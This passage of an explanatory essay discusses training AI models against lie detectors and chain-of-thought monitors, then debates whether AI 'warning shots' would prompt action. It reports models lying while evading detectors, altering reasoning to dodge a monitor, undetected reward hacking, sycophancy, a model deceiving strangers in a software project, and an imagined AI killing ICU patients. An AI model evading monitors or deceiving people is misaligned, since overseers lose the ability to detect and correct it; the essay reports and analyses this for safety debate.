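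In the experiments, the result depended on how easily the model could find such loopholes during training. When a model learned by trying out its own answers, it sometimes lied in more than 85% of them while evading the detector. It became honest if the detector was accurate enough or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training on a fixed set of answers, which involves less exploration, kept lying below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Training against a detector can therefore work, but developers can't use the same detector to confirm that it has.

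Cundy and Gleave also describe an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Many researchers therefore want developers to use monitors only to observe a model's reasoning, not to reward or penalise it.

That rule doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers may still apply indirect pressure if they use a monitor to find and repair flawed training environments. Over many training runs, they would fix the flaws that produce visible cheating and leave those that produce cheating the monitor can't see.

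A monitor can fail even without such pressure. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, no reward depended on the models' reasoning, yet a monitor that read it flagged only 18% of the reward hacking. The models mostly reasoned about the task as the prompt described it, then gave the answer the flawed reward favoured. One model wrote about staying within a word limit but produced an answer up to three times too long. The researchers had another model infer what the reward favoured and added that description to the training prompts. This improved detection because it led the models being trained to mention what the reward favoured in their reasoning.

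### Whether a noticed fault gets fixed

All these repairs cost money, and somebody has to decide that a fault is worth fixing. Companies have acted quickly when customers complained about a product. A dangerous fault in their most advanced systems might require them to stop development, which is a much harder decision. Many people who worry about AI risk expect warning shots to force that decision.

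Their argument is partly political. Governments seldom act on predictions of unlikely disasters, but they can respond to a visible failure that has already happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much stronger measures will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Engineers can also learn from a real failure, as investigators have made flying safer by studying plane crashes.

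Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the comparison with aviation in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. They note that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after it drew publicity.

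They overstate how little developers can find out, since OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward and Anthropic traced the language-switching to particular data. But these were mild faults with fairly simple causes. Their description of retraining without a full diagnosis is much more accurate for the break-ins of 2026, where Anthropic found no single root cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from a disaster. Any AI that people could stop would probably be much less capable than the superintelligence they fear, so the disaster might seem to have little to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the COVID-19 pandemic should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, whether or not a laboratory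 leak caused it, but that research largely continued. They also think a shock helps people who have a plan ready, and they cite the Iraq war as an example. After the attacks of September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause advanced AI development, makes a similar point with an imagined case. An AI controlling intensive-care equipment decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time, and the first reports blame a power cut or a bad software update. By the time investigators establish the cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

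Elmore thinks an event becomes a warning only for people who already understand what it means. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she knew enough about language to be shocked that a computer could hold a conversation. Within months she had left a job in another field to start her organisation. Most people who saw ChatGPT did not react this way. She therefore wants campaigners to explain the risks now, and considers it callous to hope for a disaster.

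Near misses are especially easy to dismiss because they do no lasting harm. The attack on a software project in July 2026 showed both that a model would deceive strangers and that human reviewers were able to stop it. People who already believe that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous, can emphasise whichever fact fits their view.

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks no warning shot is needed. In his experience, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could also turn the public against AI before any system escapes control. His main argument is that most of the disasters people cite as precedents did not threaten the politicians in charge, who could therefore wait. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten them too, so he expects them to treat it like a possible war once they understand this. Governments understood how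 destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one.

One objection is that people's beliefs about such dangers depend more on emotion than on reasoning about their own interests. It may not take a real disaster to frighten people, since a vivid story or film can also do it. The nuclear precedent also gives less reason for optimism about what governments do next. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details, and each built thousands of weapons.
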